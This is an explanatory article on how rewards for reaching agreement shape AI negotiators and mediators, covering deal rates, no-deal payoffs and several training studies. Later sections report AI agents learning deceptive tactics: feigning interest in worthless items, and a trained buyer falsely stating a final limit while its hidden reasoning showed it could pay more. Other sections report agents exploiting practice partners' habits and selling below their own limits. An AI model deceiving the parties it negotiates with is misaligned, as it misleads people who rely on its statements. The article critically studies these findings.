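# Rewarding agreement in the training of AI negotiators and mediators

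## What AI negotiators and mediators are trained to do

AI negotiators and mediators are programs, now built on large language models, that take part in talks between parties with conflicting aims. A negotiator acts for one side by making offers, arguing for them, and accepting or refusing counteroffers. *MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) gives the common definition of a mediator as a neutral third party, with no authority to decide, who helps disputants reach an agreement acceptable to both. Unlike a judge or an arbitrator, who can impose a ruling, a mediator can only ask questions, explain, make proposals and try to persuade.

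Much of the research on AI negotiators has a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of one item. Research on AI mediators uses messier disputes. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, collected 972 Chinese mediation cases, more than half of them between neighbours, relatives, or workers and employers. In both fields, developers often train or score a system by whether the talks end in a deal. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that the most widely used goal-based measure was the success rate, meaning how often an agent completes its task. For a mediator, that task is usually to bring about a settlement.

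### Reservation values, surplus and the deal rate

Suppose a seller will accept 40 dollars or more for a used bicycle, and a buyer will pay up to 60. Each figure is that party's reservation value, the worst terms it should accept given what it could get by walking away. The seller may have another offer at 40, and the buyer may have seen a similar bicycle elsewhere for 60. The prices from 40 to 60 form the zone of possible agreement, the set of terms that are no worse for any party than its reservation value. Neither party knows the other's limit, so neither can be sure that a zone exists until they find out by negotiating.

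A party's surplus is what it gains from a deal beyond its reservation value. Here the total surplus is 20 dollars. At a price of 55 dollars, the seller gains 15 and the buyer gains 5, so their surplus shares are 75% and 25%. At 41 dollars, the seller gains 1 and the buyer gains 19.

If the seller's floor is instead 70, the zone of possible agreement is empty, and any price would leave at least one side worse off than no deal. A price of 65 would leave both worse off, because the seller would give up a bicycle it values at 70 and the buyer would pay 5 more than its ceiling of 60.

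The deal rate is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) counts agreements that leave a party worse off. In the paper's tournament between five language models, 200 of the 600 items on sale had no price at which both sides could trade without a loss. Two agents with perfect judgement would therefore have had a deal rate of about 67%, lower than the 100% of two agents that closed every negotiation. When OpenAI's o3 model was the buyer and its GPT-4.1 model the seller, GPT-4.1 sold below its own floor in 11.5% of the negotiations where no such price existed.

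One remedy is to score negotiations where both sides could accept some deal separately from those where no such deal exists. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 13 language-model agents, counting a deal as a success in the first case and a failure in the second. Where a deal was possible, the leading models nearly always closed one, but they differed in how much surplus they captured. Among strong models, a high deal rate is therefore no longer much evidence of bargaining skill.

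### How training changes a dialogue model

A language model writes by choosing probable continuations of the text it is given. Developers who want it to bargain or mediate can, in two main ways, change which continuations are probable.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Bergemann and colleagues generated their examples by having another model, DeepSeek-R1, bargain against itself. They split each negotiation, typically five to ten turns long, into one exercise per turn, in which the model had to produce the next turn from everything before it. The trained model can be only roughly as good as its examples. Zhan and colleagues similarly note that models that learn from human dialogues end up copying average human behaviour.

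Reinforcement learning trains a model using a score for how each dialogue went, without examples of good turns. The model conducts many negotiations, and training makes behaviour that earned more reward more likely. Bergemann and colleagues had their model play each situation eight times, with the same item and limits, and compared each run's reward with the average of the eight. Training then made runs above the average more probable and those below it less probable.

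This method credits each run as a whole. If a run contains a courteous greeting, a fair argument and an invented deadline, and it earns a high reward, training strengthens all three. It takes many runs to separate the parts that raise the reward from the parts that don't. The model also learns only from differences in reward between runs. If the reward is 1 for any deal and all eight runs end in deals, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing from them, even if the prices ranged from 41 to 59.

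Reinforcement learning requires far more dialogues than people could supply, and it must repeat the same situation many times. Real mediations are also mostly confidential. Developers therefore use language models to play the buyer, the seller or the disputants. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the buyer in training faced a seller played by the same underlying model, and software intercepted any reply in which the seller would have gone below its cost. Without that guard, the buyer might have learned to exploit the simulated seller's mistakes. Bergemann and colleagues kept their simulated opponent, GPT-4.1, fixed throughout training, partly because two models that learn from each other simultaneously can settle into degenerate behavior.

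A mediator needs at least two simulated parties, and designers choose their temperaments. *ProMediate* (2025), a test environment for mediator agents, gives its parties conflict styles that affect how easily they give way. A "competing" party holds firm positions, while an "accommodating" one is receptive and cooperates when necessary. A mediator trained with such parties would learn about people who yield from a language model's imitation of them.

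### Why a deal makes a convenient signal

Every dialogue ends either with a deal or without one, so it is always possible to say whether the parties agreed. Checking this is easy and does not require knowing the parties' private limits or deciding whether the terms were fair. Zhang and colleagues place negotiation between mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and open-ended writing, where it cannot. They call negotiation "semi-verifiable" because the final outcome is objective, while the reasoning and language that produced it are not. Developers who need a training signal will naturally use the outcome, since a program can check it.

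Checking whether the parties have reached a deal is not always simple. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a price mentioned in free conversation may be a binding offer, a hypothetical, or a remark about the market. They solved this by making their agents submit offers and acceptances as formal commands, which software can read without interpretation. Mediated disputes can seldom be reduced to such commands, so researchers commonly have another language model read and judge the transcript.

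*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) compared such a judge with legal experts on 50 cases for each measure, using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's agreement with the experts was 0.672 on the risk that the dispute would go to court, 0.519 on whether the parties had found consensus, and 0.358 on how satisfied they were. The experts also agreed little with one another about satisfaction, at 0.344. Consensus is therefore easier to score than satisfaction, but 0.519 is only moderate agreement, so training on this judge's scores would sometimes reward settlements that experts would not recognise.

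Some employers of human mediators count deals too. *Mediation in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang, 2020) studies American used-car auction houses, where staff mediate by telephone between the seller and the highest bidder when the auction price is too low for the seller. The auction house's stated aim is to complete as many trades as possible. Mediators of personal and workplace conflicts often judge success differently. Many of the 21 professionals whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed judged it by whether the parties could talk to each other civilly afterwards, which is much harder to measure.

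### Three signals that involve agreement

Three different uses of "did they agree?" are easy to confuse.

An agreement reward is a training signal given for reaching a deal, whatever its terms. An own-outcome reward is based on the negotiator's own share of the deal, and is usually zero or less if there is no deal. An agreement benchmark counts deals after the fact to compare systems, and does not change the model. It can still influence which models people build and choose, but a high score does not show that anyone trained the system to seek agreement.

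The table applies all three to the bicycle. The agreement reward is 1 for a deal, and the own-outcome reward is the party's gain in dollars.

| Outcome | Agreement reward | Own-outcome reward, seller | Own-outcome reward, buyer | Adds to the deal rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor 40, ceiling 60: deal at 41 | 1 | 1 | 19 | Yes |
| Floor 40, ceiling 60: deal at 55 | 1 | 15 | 5 | Yes |
| Floor 40, ceiling 60: no deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
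| Floor 70, ceiling 60: deal at 65 | 1 | −5 | −5 | Yes |
| Floor 70, ceiling 60: no deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The zeros in the rows without a deal are the no-deal payoff, the reward an agent receives when talks end without agreement. People mistake an own-outcome reward for an agreement reward because both are zero when talks fail, so both give the agent a reason to close, though the reasons differ in strength. Under an own-outcome reward, an agent's expected reward is the probability of a deal multiplied by its average gain from a deal. A seller with a floor of 40 that insists on 58 and finds a buyer three times in ten averages 5.40. If it asks for 50 and closes nine times in ten, it averages 9. The seller has good reason to lower its price, but not to sell at 39, which is below its floor. Under the agreement reward in the table, selling at 39 earns the same reward as selling at 59.

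Only negotiators can have an own-outcome reward, because a mediator has no share of the deal. Liu and colleagues used one for their buyer. Agreement rewards and agreement benchmarks can be used for either role, but the reward has different consequences in each. A negotiator rewarded only for agreement can always get it by conceding, and whoever it represents then gets a worse deal. A mediator has nothing of its own to concede, so every step towards agreement must come from one of the parties, and the reward is the same whichever party takes it. The mediator that Wei and colleagues trained comes closest to this case, because its reward came from a model that judged how far the dispute was resolved.

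Language models can also be eager to settle without being rewarded for agreement. Liu and colleagues found that models with no special training in bargaining often put reaching an agreement ahead of getting a good price when they played the buyer. Some gave in within the first few turns, disclosed their limits or exceeded their budgets. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this eagerness to general training that favours fluent and agreeable text. An AI negotiator's excessive concessions are therefore weak evidence about the reward used to train it, unless the researchers also report how the same model behaved before it was trained to negotiate.

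Some AI mediators are built without reward training. Bergen and Kraus (2026) made the one in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* by writing instructions for an existing model. It talks to one person at a time before the negotiation begins. The researchers measured whether people came away better prepared and more confident, but did not count deals.

### The worry borrowed from human mediation

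A human mediator who is keen to settle may press whichever party gives way more easily, because a concession from that party takes the least work. This party, here called the pliable party, concedes more for the same amount of persuasion, and it need not have the weaker claim or the worse alternative. If the bicycle's seller drops 5 dollars after each appeal and the buyer rises by 1, the seller is the pliable one, though neither party's limit has moved. The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, as published by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York, forbid mediators to undermine a party's freedom to decide for the sake of higher settlement rates. James Wall and Suzanne Chan-Serafin, who observed 62 civil mediations for The Jury Expert's *Civil Case Mediations Observations and Conclusions* (2009), saw something close to mediators pressing the pliable party. Plaintiffs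 made larger concessions than defendants, and mediators had come to expect this and pressed plaintiffs harder, but the researchers detected no effect of this pressure on whether cases settled. Paul Scoptur, a trial lawyer who responded to the study in The Jury Expert, described plaintiffs who accept less than their case is worth because they are too tired of litigation to go on. The used-car data are somewhat reassuring, since Larsen and colleagues found that a mediator at the 75th percentile was 23% more likely to close a deal than one at the 25th, with no significant difference in price. However, the average price would also stay the same if good closers pressed the buyer in some talks and the seller in others, depending on who yielded.

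## Reward formulas and the value of walking away

Training can make an AI negotiator quick to concede, depending largely on the no-deal payoff, which is the reward it receives if talks end without agreement. The lower this payoff is, the more the negotiator loses by refusing an offer, and the more reason it has to concede. Some designers have set the payoff at zero, and others below the value of the worst possible deal.

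### Three rewards with the same penalty for failure

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) predates today's large language models. The researchers collected 6,682 conversations in which online workers haggled over goods from the classified-advertisement site Craigslist. Both sides saw the listing price, and the buyer also had a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of it. In one conversation, the item was a ten-year-old television listed at $275, and the buyer's target was $192. They agreed on $225 with delivery included.

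The researchers trained small neural networks to imitate these conversations. They then continued with reinforcement learning, using one of three rewards for each agent:

- Utility: the agent's own result. If M is the midpoint between the listing price L and the buyer's target T, the seller's utility at price P is (P − M)/(L − M). This is 1 at the listing price, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the buyer's target. The buyer's utility is the same number with the opposite sign.
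- Fairness: the gap between the two utilities, counted as a negative number, so that 0 is the best score.
- Length: the number of utterances in the dialogue, which encourages the agent to keep talking.

Under all three reward formulas, the agent received −1 if the talks ended without agreement. For the television, M is $233.50. At the price of $225, the seller's utility is therefore about −0.20, the buyer's is about 0.20, and the fairness score is about −0.41.

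Only the utility reward is an own-outcome reward, and its payoff for no deal is a severe −1. A seller also gets −1 for selling at the buyer's target, so a seller of the television would do better to accept $193 than to let the talks fail, and a buyer would do better to pay $274. With human partners, agents trained on this reward were reluctant to settle, though one might expect it to make them accept almost any deal. The table shows results for agents that first chose a rough move, such as proposing $150, and then retrieved a suitable sentence from the human conversations.

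| Training | Agreement | Own utility | Utterances | Human-likeness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (two people) | 91% | −0.07 | 10.2 | 4.3 |
| Imitation only | 84% | 0.06 | 14.0 | 3.3 |
| Utility reward | 22% | 1.00 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Fairness reward | 68% | −0.28 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| Length reward | 40% | 0.89 | 11.8 | 3.0 |

The utility-trained agent got its full target price in every deal it made, but it made deals in only 22% of conversations. If each failure counts as −1, its average reward with people was about −0.56, compared with −0.11 for the agent trained only to imitate, so utility training lowered the reward it was meant to raise. The other two agents also fell short of their training goals. The fairness-trained agent tried to settle near the midpoint, but its deals with people had an average utility gap of 0.56, compared with 0.12 after imitation alone. The length-trained agent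 asked more questions than the others and put off making offers, but its conversations were shorter than the imitating agent's.

He and colleagues trace the utility-trained agent's failures to its simulated partner. The partner had learned from human dialogues, and it often agreed after the agent had repeated the same offer for a few turns, whereas people became annoyed and left. The agent would therefore seldom have received the −1 penalty in training, so the penalty would have had little effect on its behavior. A simple hand-written agent that always proposed splitting the difference between the two current offers did better. It reached agreement in 75% of conversations, with a utility of 0.23 and a human-likeness score of 3.6.

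The researchers also trained agents that composed their sentences word by word, but these agents often repeated themselves. Three sentences made up 81.6% of everything the utility-trained version wrote. For the versions trained on the fairness and length rewards, three sentences made up all of the output. Their human-likeness scores were between 1.7 and 1.9.

### How the no-deal payoff changes a decision

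Suppose the bicycle seller with a floor of 40 dollars is offered 45. If it holds out for 55, the buyer agrees four times in ten and otherwise leaves. Accepting gains 5. With a no-deal payoff of zero, holding out gains 0.4 × 15 = 6 on average, so the seller should refuse. With a no-deal payoff of −5, holding out gains only 0.4 × 15 − 0.6 × 5 = 3 on average, so the seller should accept. The lower no-deal payoff makes the seller more willing to settle, although neither its floor nor the buyer's behaviour has changed.

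The payoff also determines which final offers a seller should accept. An agent that maximises its reward will accept any final offer that earns more than the no-deal payoff and refuse any that earns less. The price at which the two are equal is in effect the reservation value the agent learns, whatever limit its instructions contain. A well-designed own-outcome reward sets that price at the party's true limit. Under He and colleagues' utility reward, the seller's limit was the buyer's target, which the seller could not see and which had nothing to do with what the item was worth to the seller.

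### The same score for a good refusal and a bad deal

Bergemann and colleagues used an own-outcome reward that gives a negotiator no limit at all. It adds up four parts:

R = 0.5 × parsing + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × constraints + utility

Each part lies between 0 and 1, so the total can reach 2.5. Parsing is the fraction of the agent's messages that contain a valid command, and execution is the fraction of those commands that run without error. These two give the agent something to learn from early on, when it rarely completes a negotiation. The constraints part starts at 1, and the agent loses half a point if it accepts a deal worse than an offer it had earlier rejected. It loses another half if it proposes terms worse than those its opponent has already turned down. Despite the name, this part does not measure whether the agent respected its reservation value.

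Utility is the agent's share of the surplus if there is a deal and 0 if there is none. A deal beyond the agent's own limit also scores 0, so a sensible refusal gets the same score as a sale at a loss.

The bicycle example shows how this favours closing. A seller that makes no errors and behaves consistently scores 1.5 on the first three parts, whatever the outcome. With a floor of 70 and a ceiling of 60, its total is 1.5 whether it walks away or sells at a loss for 65, so training does not steer it towards either choice.

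Now suppose the floor is 40 and the ceiling is 60. Walking away still earns 1.5, while a sale at 41 earns 1.55 and a sale at 55 earns 2.25. If five of eight training runs end in refusal and three in a sale at 45, the average reward is about 1.59. The sales earn more than this and the refusals earn less, so training makes the agent more likely to sell. Cases without a zone do not counteract this effect. The agent never sees the buyer's ceiling, so it cannot easily learn to sell when there is a zone and refuse when there is not.

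The reward indirectly discourages bad deals. When a zone of possible agreement exists, a seller that goes below its floor scores 0 for utility, while one that sells at a profit scores more. Bergemann and colleagues report that loss-making deals fell from over 30% to under 5% between the 20th and 40th steps of training, so this difference in scores had some effect. But it arises only when a better deal is available, which is never the case when the zone is empty.

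### What the training did

The researchers tested this reward on two open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which have about 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained each model with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, and tested it before training and after each stage. In every test, the model played both buyer and seller, against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, an OpenAI model it had not trained against. The researchers ran 800 negotiations for each combination of model, test point, role and opponent, half of them without a zone, for a total of 19,200.

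| Seller | Measure | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B against GPT-4.1 | Deal rate, zone exists | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B against GPT-4.1 | Surplus share | 39.4% | 58.0% | 40.2% |
| 8B against o3-mini | Deal rate, zone exists | 70.3% | 56.5% | 68.5% |
| 8B against o3-mini | Surplus share | 24.8% | 64.8% | 26.1% |
| 8B against GPT-4.1 | Deals where no zone exists | 4.00% | 0.50% | 4.00% |
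| 8B against o3-mini | Deals where no zone exists | 4.00% | 0.25% | 6.50% |
| 14B against o3-mini | Deals where no zone exists | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.00% |

Fine-tuning made the sellers more selective. The 14B seller lost half of its possible deals with GPT-4.1 but took a much larger share of the surplus in the rest. Across both model sizes and both roles, fine-tuning roughly doubled the surplus share in most cases. Reinforcement learning then reversed these effects. The 14B seller again closed nearly every negotiation, and its share fell to about where it had started.

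The 8B seller's bad deals followed the same pattern. In 400 negotiations against o3-mini with no zone of possible agreement, it sold below its floor 16 times before training, once after fine-tuning, and 26 times after reinforcement learning. Buyers of both sizes almost never made bad deals at any stage.

The buyers' losses were largest on cheap goods, where the zone is narrow in dollars. Before training, the 8B buyer captured 1.8% of the surplus on the cheapest fifth of items when bargaining with o3-mini. Fine-tuning raised this to 31.5% by teaching the buyer to scale its offers to the item's value. After reinforcement learning, the difference between cheap and expensive items was nearly as large as at the start.

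Bergemann and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reward. They say fine-tuning teaches a model to hold out for good terms, while reinforcement learning teaches it to close deals. The 14B seller's results fit this explanation well. It closed twice as many deals at a somewhat lower share, which raised its average utility score against GPT-4.1 from about 0.29 to 0.40, where failed talks count as zero.

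It does not fit most of the other results. The same calculation, deal rate multiplied by surplus share, gives a lower figure after reinforcement learning in six of the eight combinations of model size, role and opponent. The 14B buyer fell from about 0.32 to 0.21 against GPT-4.1. The 8B buyer did worse still, because its deal rate fell from 86.3% to 69.8% while its surplus share halved. A preference for closing cannot explain a fall in the deal rate, and the reward alone cannot explain why training would lower the quantity it weights most heavily. Something else in the training must have contributed, but the published figures do not show what it was.

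The reward formula better explains the bad deals. It does not score selling below the floor any lower than leaving, and the 8B seller lost the restraint that fine-tuning had given it. An agent trained this way has a reason to lower its demands whenever talks are about to fail, and no reason to stop at its own limit. A reward that scores a good refusal and a bad acceptance the same can therefore make the trained agent itself the one that gives in, even though the reward is for the agent's own share and includes no bonus for agreement itself.

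The evidence for this is still thin. The researchers describe the work as a pilot study, with one training opponent and one training method. They propose an explicit penalty for deals beyond the reservation value, but they did not train any model with this or another corrected reward to see whether the bad deals would stop. The 14B seller received the same reward as the 8B seller and accepted almost no bad deals, possibly because it was better at following its written instructions, which forbade them. But the two models differed in training as well as size, because the researchers adjusted less than 1% of the 14B model's parameters and all of the 8B model's. They also did not directly measure how far each agent lowered its demands for a given amount of persuasion. The 8B seller made more bad deals with o3-mini than with GPT-4.1, as one would expect of a pliable party facing a tougher opponent,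 but a difference of ten in 400 could be chance.

### Making a bad deal worse than no deal

Liu and colleagues trained their buyer on a formula that separates the two outcomes. If B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the agreed price, the reward for a deal is

R = (B − P)/|B − C|

with anything below −1 raised to −1. Quitting, or running out of turns, earns 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the talks end at once with a reward of −1.

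If the buyer's budget is 60 and the seller's cost is 40, a price of 45 earns the buyer 15/20, or 0.75, and a price of 60 earns nothing. At the buyer's true limit, then, a deal and a refusal earn the same. If the budget is 60 and the cost is 70, there is no zone of possible agreement, and the lowest price open to the seller is 70, which earns the buyer −10/10, or −1. Higher prices also earn −1, because the reward can't go any lower. So whenever there is no zone, a deal earns the buyer one point less than quitting, whereas under Bergemann and colleagues' reward the two earn the same.

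The buyer learned to refuse deals when there was no zone of possible agreement, and its average reward in those cases rose from −0.438 towards zero during training. Where a zone existed, its average reward rose from 0.024 to 0.826, so it had not simply learned to walk away from every negotiation. On products not seen in training, the untrained model exceeded its budget in 10.4% of negotiations and the trained model in 0.1%.

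A buyer that quits promptly and one that stalls until the turns run out both score zero. The formula therefore gives the buyer a reason to refuse a bad deal but no reason to do so quickly, which might matter to a person waiting on the other side. Talks with no zone of possible agreement did remain longer than the others, as the buyer looked for an overlap before giving up.

The trained buyer was also willing to walk away from deals. Liu and colleagues tested it against GPT-5.4 as the seller, an opponent it had not faced before. The trained buyer closed 75% of these negotiations, while GPT-5.4 in the buyer's role closed 91%, but the trained buyer's average reward was higher, at 0.41 compared with 0.18.

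This is not a controlled comparison with Bergemann and colleagues' reward, because the two teams used different models and opponents, and the buyer in the second experiment had no supervised fine-tuning. Also, sellers made almost all the bad deals in the first experiment, while the second trained a buyer.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fill part of this gap in a follow-up, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*. They trained a seller that talks separately to three buyers and has too few messages to bargain with all of them at length. A deal at price P earns the seller (P − C)/(L − C), capped at 1, where C is its cost and L is the public list price. Ending without a deal earns 0. An offer or acceptance below cost earns −1, as does a message in the wrong format. At the start of training, the seller went below its cost in about a quarter of negotiations. After 12 training steps, the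 rate fell to about 0.5% and stayed there.

The seller's next phase resembles the closing habit that Bergemann and colleagues describe. Between steps 12 and 30, it raised its deal rate from about 46% to 62%, but it sold at prices close to cost. Since failing to reach a deal earned zero, even a tiny profit was an improvement. It learned to bargain for more only after step 30, and by step 72 its deals captured about 68% of the range between cost and list price. The training phases in Bergemann and colleagues' account end at step 58, so their models may have stopped at a similar stage, which further training would have corrected. But the steps in the two experiments involve different numbers of negotiations, and no one has continued the earlier runs to find out.

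### Making no deal worse than any deal

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, took the opposite approach. They trained four models from Google's Gemma 4 family, with 2.3 to 31 billion effective parameters, to act as sellers negotiating contracts with seven to ten terms, such as price, delivery and service. A seller's reward for a contract ranged from 0 for the worst possible contract to 1 for the best. Failing to reach an agreement earned −0.3. Badly formed messages and overly long talks also brought small deductions.

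Even the worst contract therefore earned more than no contract, and the researchers note that this leaves the seller without an outside option. The table compares the five own-outcome rewards by the limit an agent learns from each.

| Reward | No-deal payoff | Payoff for a bad deal | Worst final offer worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, seller's utility | −1 | Falls to −1 at the buyer's target | The buyer's target price |
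| Bergemann and colleagues, utility part | 0 | 0 | No limit: any loss scores the same as leaving |
| Liu and colleagues, single buyer | 0 | Below 0, down to −1 | The buyer's budget |
| Liu and colleagues, seller with three buyers | 0 | −1 | The seller's cost |
| Tabacof and Joglekar, seller | −0.3 | 0 or slightly more | The worst contract possible |

Tabacof and Joglekar's two larger sellers did not give way easily, although the formula alone would lead one to expect it. Before training, these models, with 12 and 31 billion parameters, reached agreement in every one of 1,152 test negotiations. After training they still did so in at least 99.8%, and they obtained better terms. The 12-billion model's average score rose from 0.525 to 0.588, and the 31-billion model's from 0.542 to 0.620. When nearly every run ends in a deal, the no-deal payoff rarely enters the comparison. The runs then differ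 mainly in their terms, so training mostly changes the terms.

The smallest seller even became less likely to agree, despite the penalty. Under the standard settings, its deal rate fell from 93.9% to 90.9%, while its average score in the deals it made rose from 0.469 to 0.496. In another run, the researchers let each training step change this model ten times as much. Its deal rate dropped to 87.6%, and in failed talks it repeated the same refusal to concede in all twelve of its turns.

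That stubbornness had worked against the buyers in training, two of OpenAI's GPT models. In the tests, the seller's score improved by 0.112 against a newer GPT model but did not improve against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Eight years earlier, He and colleagues' agent had failed with people for much the same reason, after practising on a partner that gave in to insistence. The no-deal payoff sets the penalty for a breakdown, but the opponents in training determine how often the agent incurs it, so an agent that practises with partners who yield can learn to be stubborn even when the penalty is heavy.

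The contract experiment cannot show how these sellers would respond to an offer they should refuse. Every negotiation had possible contracts that counted as better than no contract, so walking away was never the right choice and the sellers had no chance to learn to do it. If a company with alternatives, such as a better offer from another customer, used one of these sellers, it would be relying on instructions to make the model refuse, because training had never rewarded the model for refusing.

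## Feigned interest and other tactics learned from reward

Rewarding an agent for its own outcome affects what it says during the talks as well as when it settles. The best-known example comes from a 2017 Facebook experiment, which people often cite as a case of chatbots learning to lie.

### The 2017 Facebook experiment

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, asked pairs of online workers to divide five to seven books, hats and balls between them. Each worker saw a private value for every object, and the values added up to 10 points. Some objects were worth something to both workers, so they could not both score 10. After ten turns they could give up, in which case both scored zero. The workers reached agreement in 80.1% of the 5,808 dialogues collected, and the average score was 6.0.

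The researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate the dialogues. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily, so they tried two ways to improve it, one of which was reinforcement learning. A copy of the network held 4,086 practice negotiations with a second copy and learned from its own scores. The researchers kept the second copy fixed because, when both copies learned, their language drifted away from human language.

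The other improvement was planning during the conversation, which required no further training. Before each turn, the agent drafted ten messages and simulated five continuations of the dialogue for each. It then sent the message with the highest average score. Lewis and colleagues noted that this could favour deception. The workers had generally been honest, so the network trained to imitate them would rarely produce a misleading message, but the planner would choose one if it led to high simulated scores.

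In one dialogue with a person, an agent that combined both improvements valued two hats at 5 points each, and four books and a ball at nothing. The person valued each book at 1 point, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2. The agent first offered the person the ball and asked for everything else. The person refused, falsely saying that the ball was worth nothing to them. The agent then asked for only the hats and offered the rest, and the person accepted. The agent scored 10 and the person 6. The agent could give up the books as a concession because it had first asked for them, even though it had no use for them. If they had split the hats and the person had kept everything else, the agent would have scored 5 and the person 8.

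Lewis and colleagues describe this as feigning interest in a worthless item in order to "compromise" later, and conclude that their agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. The transcript alone supports a weaker conclusion. The agent never said it valued the books. It made a large opening demand, and asking for worthless objects as well had no downside. The person made the only false statement in the dialogue. It is also unclear how much the training contributed, because planning can select such a message without reinforcement learning.

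Two other habits annoyed or frustrated the agents' partners. The agents sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer. In the human dialogues, messages that began this way usually came at the end, and the other person rarely went on negotiating. The researchers suggest that the agents therefore learned to expect offers that began this way to be accepted. The agents also tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the imitating network than on people.

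These results are not evidence about agreement rewards, because the agent was rewarded for its own score. Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of feigned interest but give no rate, so the experiment does not show that the tactic was common. They also did not compare dialogues with and without it to see whether it raised scores.

### Why people walked away

The strongest agent nearly always reached a deal with the imitating network, but did so in little more than half of its conversations with people. A failed negotiation counts as zero in the scores below.

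| Agent | Agreement with imitating network | Agreement with people | Agent's score with people | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 87.9% | 76.5% | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.9% | 67.3% | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Planning | 92.9% | 72.1% | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Both | 94.4% | 57.2% | 4.6 | 4.2 |

When the strongest agent reached a deal with a person, it scored 8.0 on average, compared with 6.2 for the imitating network. But so many people walked away that its overall average was 4.6, slightly below the imitating network's 4.7. Reinforcement learning alone lowered the agent's score with people. Combining the two methods mainly reduced the people's average, from 5.8 to 4.2, with no gain for the agent.

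The people who left gave up points, since any deal with at least one useful object was worth more than zero. Lewis and colleagues say that people often preferred leaving to giving in to an uncompromising opponent. The imitating network did not capture this preference, so nothing in the practice negotiations or the simulated continuations showed the agent that stubbornness could end the talks. A year later, the utility-trained agent built by He and colleagues failed with people for a similar reason.

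### Training both sides at once

Recent language models trained on the same task show a related weakness. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen-3.5 to divide the books, hats and balls. The reward was again the agent's own share, with zero for no deal and a penalty for invalid moves. Some agents practised with a fixed partner. Others learned in pairs, each updating separately on its own reward and sometimes practising with an older version of its partner. The table gives agreement rates for the larger models in 1,000 test scenarios.

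| Training | With practice partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Qwen partner | 89.7% | 79.4% | 59.6% | 56.3% |
| Fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro partner | 86.4% | 88.4% | 86.4% | 46.2% |
| Learned as a pair, first agent | 97.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 71.9% |
| Learned as a pair, second agent | 97.4% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 70.6% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent with a fixed partner learns to exploit that partner's habits. This explains why the agreement rate of the agent that practised with Qwen fell by 30 percentage points when it met DeepSeek. It is a weaker explanation for the agent that practised with DeepSeek, which did just as well with GLM-5.2, a model it had never met, and failed mainly with its own copy. Two agents that both hold out for a large share could deadlock even if neither had learned anything peculiar to its practice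 partner.

The agents that learned as a pair did not reach agreement by making larger concessions. If failed talks count as zero, they averaged between 56% and 63% of the value of all the objects when negotiating with GLM-5.2, compared with 52% for the agent that had practised with DeepSeek. Training with a partner that changes therefore seems to be a good way to prevent breakdowns between language models. Wang and colleagues did not test the agents with people on this task or measure deception, so it is unknown whether agents trained in pairs feign interest less often or still feign it but without driving their partners away.

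### How a buyer learned to hold out

Liu and colleagues trained a buyer, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, by rewarding it for its share of the surplus. The buyer went through a temporary period of deadlock during training. It practised on products listed on Amazon, and each training step, or iteration, covered 512 negotiations of up to six rounds.

The buyer began by opening close to its budget, but over the first 12 iterations it learned to open far lower. Between iterations 12 and 20 its offers were so low that the seller kept refusing. Conversations grew longer, the deal rate fell to its lowest point, and the average reward stopped rising because a few very cheap purchases were offset by many failed negotiations that earned zero. From iteration 20 to 30 the buyer raised its opening offers a little and made more deals. After iteration 30 its opening offers fell again, but the deal rate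 held at about 90%. The researchers attribute the difference to persuasion the buyer had learned by then.

They illustrate the change with a bottle of cologne listed at $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. Before training, the buyer opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, the buyer offered $56 and said truthfully that this was its maximum. The seller accepted, leaving the buyer with no surplus.

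After training, the buyer opened at $10 and falsely said it was really tight on budget. The seller replied, also falsely, that it could not go below $30. The buyer offered $25, and the seller asked for $35. The buyer then offered $30 and said, "I can go no higher." In reasoning hidden from the seller, it had just noted that $35 was still under its budget and described $30 as a strong pressure point. The seller accepted, and the buyer captured about 79% of the available surplus, partly by making a false statement about its limit.

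The transcripts do not show that training taught the buyer to bluff. The buyer's instructions included a sample reply that pleaded a tight budget, so it had that line from the start. The seller, which had received no bargaining training, misstated its limit too. Reinforcement learning can make a familiar bluff more frequent if it increases the reward, but Liu and colleagues did not count false statements before and after training. Their evidence for better persuasion is mostly indirect, because it consists of the buyer making lower offers, talking for longer and still closing its deals. Their later seller, which bargains with several buyers at once, learned to anchor the price, or make an extreme first offer to pull later offers towards it, and to ask questions that help reveal a buyer's budget.

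### Measuring dishonesty

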